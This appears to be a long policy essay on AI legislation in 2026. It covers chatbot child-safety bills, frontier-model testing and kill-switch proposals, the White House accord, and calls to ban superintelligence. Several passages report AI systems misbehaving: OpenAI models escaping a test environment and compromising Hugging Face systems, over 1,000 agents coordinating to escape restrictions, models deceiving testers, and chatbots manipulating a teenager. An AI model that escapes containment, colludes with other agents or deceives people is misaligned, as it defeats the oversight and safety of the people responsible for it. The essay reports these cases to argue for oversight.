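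State and territorial attorneys general agreed early on the need to protect children from AI. In September 2023, 54 of them asked Congress to study how people could use AI to exploit children. In August 2025, 44 wrote directly to AI companies, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. They warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Republicans from Tennessee and South Carolina led that letter with Democrats from Illinois and North Carolina. These letters count only as signatures on the scale of support, but attorneys general, unlike most signatories of open letters, can follow a letter with a lawsuit.

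### Why these measures are easier to support

Senators considering a chatbot bill can meet the people it is meant to help, but a committee considering the theft of a frontier model has no such witnesses. Megan Garcia, who had publicly opposed the moratorium, told senators that her son Sewell Setzer "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", as K-12 Dive reports. Hawley spoke about Setzer's death before the committee voted on the GUARD Act, with bereaved parents watching. No one voted against the bill, which would have been uncomfortable to do in front of the parents.

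These harms have also already happened, so legislators don't need to form an opinion about future AI. A libertarian and a labour progressive may disagree about whether a model could ever escape human control, but both can examine the chat logs as evidence of harm. Companies can dispute whether the chatbot caused a death, but they can't dismiss the danger as hypothetical.

Product liability law already offers a way to deal with such cases, since a manufacturer can owe damages when a defective product injures someone. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI go ahead and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. Blackburn similarly said that technology companies must "accept responsibility for the foreseeable harms that their products cause". A pro-business conservative can accept liability more easily than a new regulator, since courts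 have long applied the same principle to carmakers and toymakers.

Liability is less useful against catastrophe. A company that contributed to thousands of deaths might not have enough money to compensate the families, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. Both problems are reasons for safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, but legislators would have to pass those rules based on a forecast.

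### Objections from civil-liberties groups and libertarians

Massie called the Take It Down Act "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse", according to WKBW. The most practical worry is wrongful removal. A website risks a penalty if it leaves up an illegal image, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will delete whatever someone reports, which could include satire or news. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports a separate objection from encryption advocates, that a private messaging service can't check images it has no way of seeing.

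Supporters can reply that a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon, and that a complainant must sign the request and state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. Speed does matter to victims, but the law could have kept the deadline and still penalised people who knowingly file false reports. Democratic senator Cory Booker had concerns about the bill's scope but backed it after some changes.

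Age checks affect many more people. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reports that the GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify users' ages. Adults would therefore also have to give up some privacy. The KIDS Act has no explicit requirement, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the same result. Companies would have to protect users they know to be minors, so to avoid liability they will probably ask for passports or driving licences, or scan faces. Some companies already check ages voluntarily, including the gaming platform Roblox for its chat feature. This shows that age checks are feasible, but a law would make them much harder to avoid, so the privacy objection remains.

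Free-speech groups also think these bills give government too much influence over what people can say and read. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that officials may punish people who misuse a platform but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Supporters answer that they are regulating the design of a product. This argument is most convincing for features such as reminders that a chatbot isn't human. It is least convincing for a duty to prevent depression, because that could lead a company to suppress frank discussion of depression.

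Courts may decide whether some of these rules stand. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the tools and Musk but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad.

Ambrose objects that legislators are copying age checks and bans that didn't work for social media, and that these measures would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know there is a problem. Blumenthal also distrusts voluntary measures. "I'm done with 'trust us'", he said at the committee vote, according to his office.

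### Does the support carry over to catastrophic risk?

Cruz's record suggests that support for child protection rules often doesn't carry over to rules on catastrophic risk. Within weeks of Trump signing the Take It Down Act, Cruz was leading the effort to stop states from regulating AI. By September 2026 he was working with Klobuchar again, on the bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan reports that the bill would also put a duty of care on AI companies, the same legal idea that senators want for social media. This is the best sign of carry-over, but Cruz may have had other reasons to work on the bill, since he would get preemption of state laws in return and AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

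Hawley and Blumenthal support both child protection rules and rules on catastrophic risk. They proposed licensing powerful AI models in September 2023, two years before they introduced the GUARD Act, so the deaths linked to chatbots didn't prompt their interest in regulating powerful AI. Blackburn more plausibly moved from one issue to the other, starting with children's online safety and later supporting the AI whistleblower bill.

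California offers a direct comparison because its legislature passed SB 243, on chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier model safety, in the same week. The final Senate votes were 33–3 on SB 243 and 29–8 on SB 53, and the Assembly votes were 59–1 and 59–7. At least five of the eight senators who opposed SB 53 did not vote against SB 243. So a few legislators accept rules for children but reject rules on catastrophic risk, and the business groups that opposed SB 53 may have influenced them.

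Putting child protection and catastrophic risk rules in one bill has not reliably helped. Utah's HB 286 combined them in a Republican state where child safety is popular, but it failed after the White House opposed it.

Child protection can even be used to remove other safety rules. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators to block state AI laws for three years in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn was leading the work on the text, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. A year earlier she had helped defeat the moratorium because it endangered these protections. If federal law provided them, she and many of the parents would have much less reason to defend state authority, and AI safety advocates could lose the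 state frontier laws.

Congress has not passed that trade, but in his executive order of December 2025, Trump had already told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety. The order made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk.

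## Which bills to test, block or shut down AI models have sponsors in both parties?

Five of the six main federal proposals to test, block or shut down AI models have had sponsors in both parties. The exception is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in December 2026. Three of the other five had only one Republican sponsor when they were announced. The remaining two, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act that grew out of it, had three sponsors from each party, but the latest version of the FRONTIER Act has no Republican sponsor. None of the six is law.

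### What each proposal would do

| Proposal | Regulator | Who is covered | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Hand over models and data for government tests | No release unless the developer takes part |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | None |
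| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, outside verifiers | Temporary emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security Department | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power, and companies earning $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system | Emergency orders, up to full shutdown |
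| SAFE AI Act draft (late 2026) | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Frontier models | Admit government testers and meet government standards | Blocked releases and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models | Get approval before release | Refusal of approval |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the oldest of these bills. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing models for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a covered model without taking part in the testing, even as open source, would pay at least $1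 million a day.

That ban applies only if the developer doesn't cooperate, so a company could take part, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The bill would mainly give Congress information. It would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The options could include nationalisation if tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, which is a surprising idea in a Republican senator's bill. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

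The draft Great American AI Act would have given the government no power to stop a model. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, called it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. The draft would have required audits twice a year and given CAISI, which began under an executive order, a basis in law and its own funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also included a provision for labour progressives that would have required companies to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, as Semafor noted.

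Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, called that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The new bill did include a power to stop models.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents, including a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation,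 a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

The Illinois audits only check whether a company follows its own plan. The verifier would also judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with more risk than a less useful one.

If a verifier decides that an unreleased model could soon help someone attack a power grid and kill dozens of people, it has three days to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the danger is too close to allow a warning, the Secretary can issue a provisional order without one, which expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A company that ignored an order could pay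 up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the whole system down. In an emergency, the Homeland Security Department could order anything from reduced capabilities to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

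A switch works only on computers that the company controls. If thieves have copied the weights, or a model has copied itself elsewhere, shutting down the developer's own system would leave the other copy running. The bill also requires no tests that might reveal the danger earlier. If it covers only companies that meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, it would not cover a well-funded developer with few sales. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would, because they apply to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold.

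### Testing and growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the other two frontier bills now under discussion, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

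The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model both before its release and before the company used it internally. Internal use matters because a developer may use its best model for its own coding and research months before customers see it. The government would set the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The other two bills leave the assessments to independent verification organisations, and the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

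The SAFE draft is the only bill in the table that deals directly with how fast AI improves. Under it, CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The provision is a response to fears of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can check the results.

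A limit on capabilities targets what people worry about, but officials would need a reliable way to measure how much more capable one model is than another. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is easier to check, but critics of compute thresholds point out that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit. The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

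The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A company whose model broke into another company's systems might have to pay for the damage even if nobody had told the model to do it.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the testing rules would take effect on 1 January 2029. Developers could release several generations of models before then. A new president would take office less than three weeks after the rules took effect and would decide how seriously to enforce them.

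Some delay is reasonable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators who can test the most advanced models and then write standards for those models. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department only 180 days for its main rules, though these are simpler because private verifiers would do most of the checking. A better schedule for SAFE might start the tests early with CAISI's existing methods and require companies to pass them only once the standards were ready. The delay may still change, since Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, according to the announcement from Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

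### How the politics moved in 2026

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. Bullock thinks the change was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill within days, and Lieu argued that the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. The FRONTIER Act came out the same day, but most of it was already in the June draft, so the incident can't have inspired the whole bill.

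It is unclear whether any of these bills would have prevented the escape. It happened during a test, and more testing would have created more chances for a similar incident. A government evaluator on site may or may not have noticed the weak containment. The incident was politically useful because it gave legislators a real case of lost control to cite, much as parents whose teenagers had died gave them real cases to cite for chatbot bills.

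In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill, writing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the proposal with the most powerful backers. Thune, as majority leader, could put it on the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it. Congressional sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that no other bill had a chance before 2027. Cruz said it was meant to deal with catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats", but the powers that Stan reported, a duty of care and authority to block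 unsafe models, could reach much further.

By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said he was frustrated, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The plan to override state laws was probably one of the obstacles. On 16 September, a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), had urged senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Some of the Democrats' allies also wanted more than Cruz was likely to accept. Representative Ro Khanna of California, for example, wanted certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

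Republicans had little reason to hurry, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act first. Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Trump went further on 14 September, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A Republican senator who voted for the bill would have contradicted the president weeks before an election.

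Since the election, some members have been preparing for the next Congress. According to Newsweek, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of George Whitesides, Beyer and Moran would be the first in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security of advanced AI. As an informal group, a caucus can't approve bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers and both parties, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, which could send bills to the floor of each chamber. An AI committee with the same power could settle which committee handles AI, a question that has held up the whistleblower bill, but the existing committees would have to give up some of their authority. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House.

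### White House reviews and outside auditors

The Trump administration began with informal, nominally voluntary reviews of new models. Lieu said the Commerce Department had also used its compulsory powers under export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. If Lieu's account is right, the executive branch had limited the use of commercial models by July without any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

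On 29 September, the day the failure of the Senate talks became public, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies made four commitments, centred on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not about superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump also signed an executive order adopting the term, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*.

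The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the companies in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

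These audits are more definite than the earlier promises. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, so that careless audit firms can't undercut careful ones. This is a real danger when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The July FRONTIER Act would partly address it by having the Commerce Department license the verifiers and congressional auditors report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry.

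The accord may also have made legislation harder to pass. A Republican who doesn't want to vote for a new regulator can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Supporters of a law can reply that a company may abandon a voluntary promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

### One Republican or a broad base?

| Proposal | Republicans at launch | Democrats at launch | Stage reached |
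|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Blumenthal | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act draft | Obernolte and two others | Trahan and two others | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None | Trahan | Revised text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | Lieu | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Maloy | Jacobs, Beyer | Discussion draft |
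| MONITOR Act | None | Schiff | Introduced |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the broadest sponsorship, though its six sponsors are a very small part of the House. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana as the other two Republicans. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own frontier safety rules, which was probably a large part of what Republicans were getting from the deal. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

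Moran, Beyer and Suhas Subramanyam each sponsor one of these proposals and are also founding an AI caucus, so fewer members are doing this work than the number of bills and caucuses suggests. None of the proposals appears to have won a committee vote, which puts them behind the chip bills and Hawley's chatbot bill.

The Republicans involved come from different parts of the party and give different reasons. Hawley talks about large technology companies, civil liberties and labour protections. Moran says "stewardship", a word with religious associations that many social conservatives would recognise, means keeping human control over technology. Maloy wants developers to "show they've done their homework" and stresses that Utah could still make its own rules. Obernolte and Franklin make a more conventional business argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national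 rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte on giving developers "clear rules of the road" and Franklin on covering only a handful of companies.

This variety suggests a broader coalition is possible, but these members have not agreed on one bill. Maloy wants to keep state authority, which Obernolte's bill would have reduced. Hawley would give the job to the Energy Department, Moran to Homeland Security and the others to Commerce. A Republican leader who preferred no law could leave these disagreements unresolved.

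The kill switch bill's named supporters outside Congress are all AI safety or AI policy groups, such as ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. The September letter to Senate leaders had a wider range of signers, including Common Cause, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits but did not endorse a particular bill. It is easier to agree on principles, which leave open the questions that divided the Senate negotiators.

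Most Republican voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted a guaranteed off switch, so a lack of public support is not the main obstacle. One House Republican sponsored the bill that would require one.

### The arguments over licensing and shutdown powers

Johnson objects that rules would slow American companies down. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that people will use powerful AI more readily if they trust that someone can stop it. That is a fair defence of the kill switch bill, which would have little effect on a company until an emergency. It doesn't work for the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, because their purpose is to slow development when it becomes too fast to control. Supporters of those limits have to argue that the delay is worth it, and they would need to address competition with China.

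Another objection is that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while a new competitor might wait months for approval with no revenue. According to Newsweek, Thomas Massie, the departing Kentucky Republican, argues that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund politicians' campaigns.

High thresholds partly solve this problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a start-up would not need a permanent verifier until it had spent $10 billion on AI development and had $5 billion in revenue. But a threshold doesn't help a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor they have most reason to fear. The problem is most serious for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before every release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model unless the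 government found an imminent danger, so delays by officials would do less harm to competition.

Slow officials would also be a problem for safety. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed testing system, reviewers warn that a required test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If the agency can't keep up with new models, it must either delay them all or approve some it hasn't properly examined.

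Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology are less sure, because such a market would have to start from nothing. With only about five frontier developers to assess, they think the government might do the work faster and more independently. SAFE's sponsors have chosen government testers. That seems the better choice for so few companies if Congress pays enough to hire good testers, which it may not. The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal prefer, already has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of secret research.

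Even expert testers will miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, calls testing before release important but "not enough", and wants companies to report problems that appear later. The FRONTIER Act combines testing before release with reporting of later problems. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents.

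The most serious objection, which Londoño raised about official vetting, is that politicians could use the power to punish companies they dislike. A government could threaten a developer whose chatbot criticised it or whose executives funded the other party, and the threat might work without a formal order.

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protections against this. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and state what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

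Those rules might give a company more protection than it has now, since the administration can already act through export controls or private pressure. But an official could still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign access to the model. And 45 days is a long time to be off the market, even if a judge later finds the order unjustified.

The SAFE sponsors also promise due process. Their bill needs it more, because a Secretary who can refuse any release that seems unacceptably dangerous has more discretion than one who must first determine that a catastrophe is imminent. Democrats have written most of these powers even though an administration they distrust would hold them, and Republicans would have to accept that a Democrat may hold them after 2028.

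## Who has signed calls to halt superintelligence, and have legislators followed?

People who agree on little else have signed calls to halt superintelligence, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Few legislators have followed them. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, no Republican joined them. More than 125 British lawmakers have signed a statement about its dangers that asks for regulation but doesn't mention a ban.

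### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The earliest of the four main letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The pause would not have covered other AI research or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

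The letter has 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 at its launch, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The best-known signers were scientists and people from the technology industry, not elected politicians. The demand was specific enough that anyone could check whether a company had met it, and no leading developer did.

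Some AI ethics advocates opposed the letter. It cited a well-known paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, but they publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* avoided most of these disputes by asking for very little. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. The pause letter would have stopped their labs, but they could agree with this sentence and keep building. Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, also signed. The list has hundreds of names rather than tens of thousands, but the organisers checked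 them by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, again called for a halt, but this time to a technology nobody had built yet. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

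This statement drew signatories from a much wider political range. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Rice, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Pope on AI. Gizmodo adds former members of Congress from both parties, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* mentions evangelical leaders.

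The wording probably helped. A populist who distrusts OpenAI can agree that the public should have a say before the company builds superintelligence, and a scientist can agree that nobody knows how to control it. Neither has to give up a product they already use. Politics had also changed since 2023. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) linked Bannon's signature to possible unease on the populist right, while people with Silicon Valley ties held influential jobs in the Trump administration.

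The institute has published two very different signature totals for the statement. The statement's own page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another page on the institute's website shows 134,015. The named signers are better evidence of cross-camp support than either total.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition almost word for word as one of 33 principles. Others deal with chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, AI monopolies, privacy, criminal penalties for executives and legal personhood for AI, which the signers reject. More than 200 organisations have endorsed it. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America on one side, and the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders on the other. (The number itself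 means little, since the list also has a travel website and a Christian school, and names several groups twice.)

Bannon, Beck and Rice all signed again. So did Ralph Nader, Megan Garcia and Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California. Religious leaders are prominent on the list, including a Catholic priest, a rabbi and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The principles on family and faith may matter more to many social conservatives than the one on superintelligence.

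The declaration's long list of demands lets each camp sign for its own reasons. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of the declaration's general vision and noted that some provisions on liability "will need elaboration". So a signature on the declaration is weaker evidence of support for banning superintelligence than one on the 2025 statement, which asks only for that.

Leaders of the big AI companies did not sign the declaration. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said the organisers deliberately excluded figures such as Altman and Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The pro-technology right and the national-security hawks in Congress who wrote the chip bills also did not sign the two later letters.

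### What British parliamentarians signed

The lawmakers who support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They want the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligence, but it did not ask these lawmakers to support one.

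Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters on 30 July. They range from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to Sir Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives. The list includes the bishops of Oxford and Hereford, who sit in the House of Lords. It also includes Baroness Foster, a former leader of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionists, and Claire Hanna, who leads a party that wants a united Ireland.

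ControlAI's list doesn't show parties, but support looks less even across them when the names are matched to the 2024 election results. The May 2026 version includes 44 members of the House of Commons, about 7% of the chamber. Twenty-five of them won their seats for Labour, three for the Conservatives and none for Reform UK, the main party of the populist right. Labour won more than three times as many seats as the Conservatives, but even allowing for that, its MPs were more than twice as likely to sign. Most of the Conservative signers sit in the House of Lords, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. About a quarter of all signers sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which don't control national security policy.

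One Labour signer, Alex Sobel, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict work on its precursors, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison. But private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

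ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany does call for a prohibition, under an international "trust but verify" regime. It lists one supporter, Bundestag member Matthias David Mieves. That may be because the German campaign is younger, but the difference also fits the pattern of the open letters, where weaker demands attracted people who had more to lose by signing.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

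Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. This goes further than the 2025 statement, which would allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

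*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the ban and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that do. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Penalties that severe need a clear definition of the offence, but supporters of a ban have used several different definitions.

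| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
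| Sobel's British bill, 2026 | AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities |

The first September version might have made existing products illegal, because current frontier models already match people across a broad range of tasks. The second version sets a higher threshold, but a court would still have to decide what "most" means and which humans to compare the system with.

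The bill also lists warning signs called precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar presented the bill as a ban on AI systems that display such traits, but the section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, describes self-modification as a sign to watch for. The difference matters because developers have already caught models deceiving people in tests.

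The sponsors base much of their case on the companies' statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders and Casar argue that recent incidents show the companies losing control, including the one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to escape their restrictions. According to the sponsors, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

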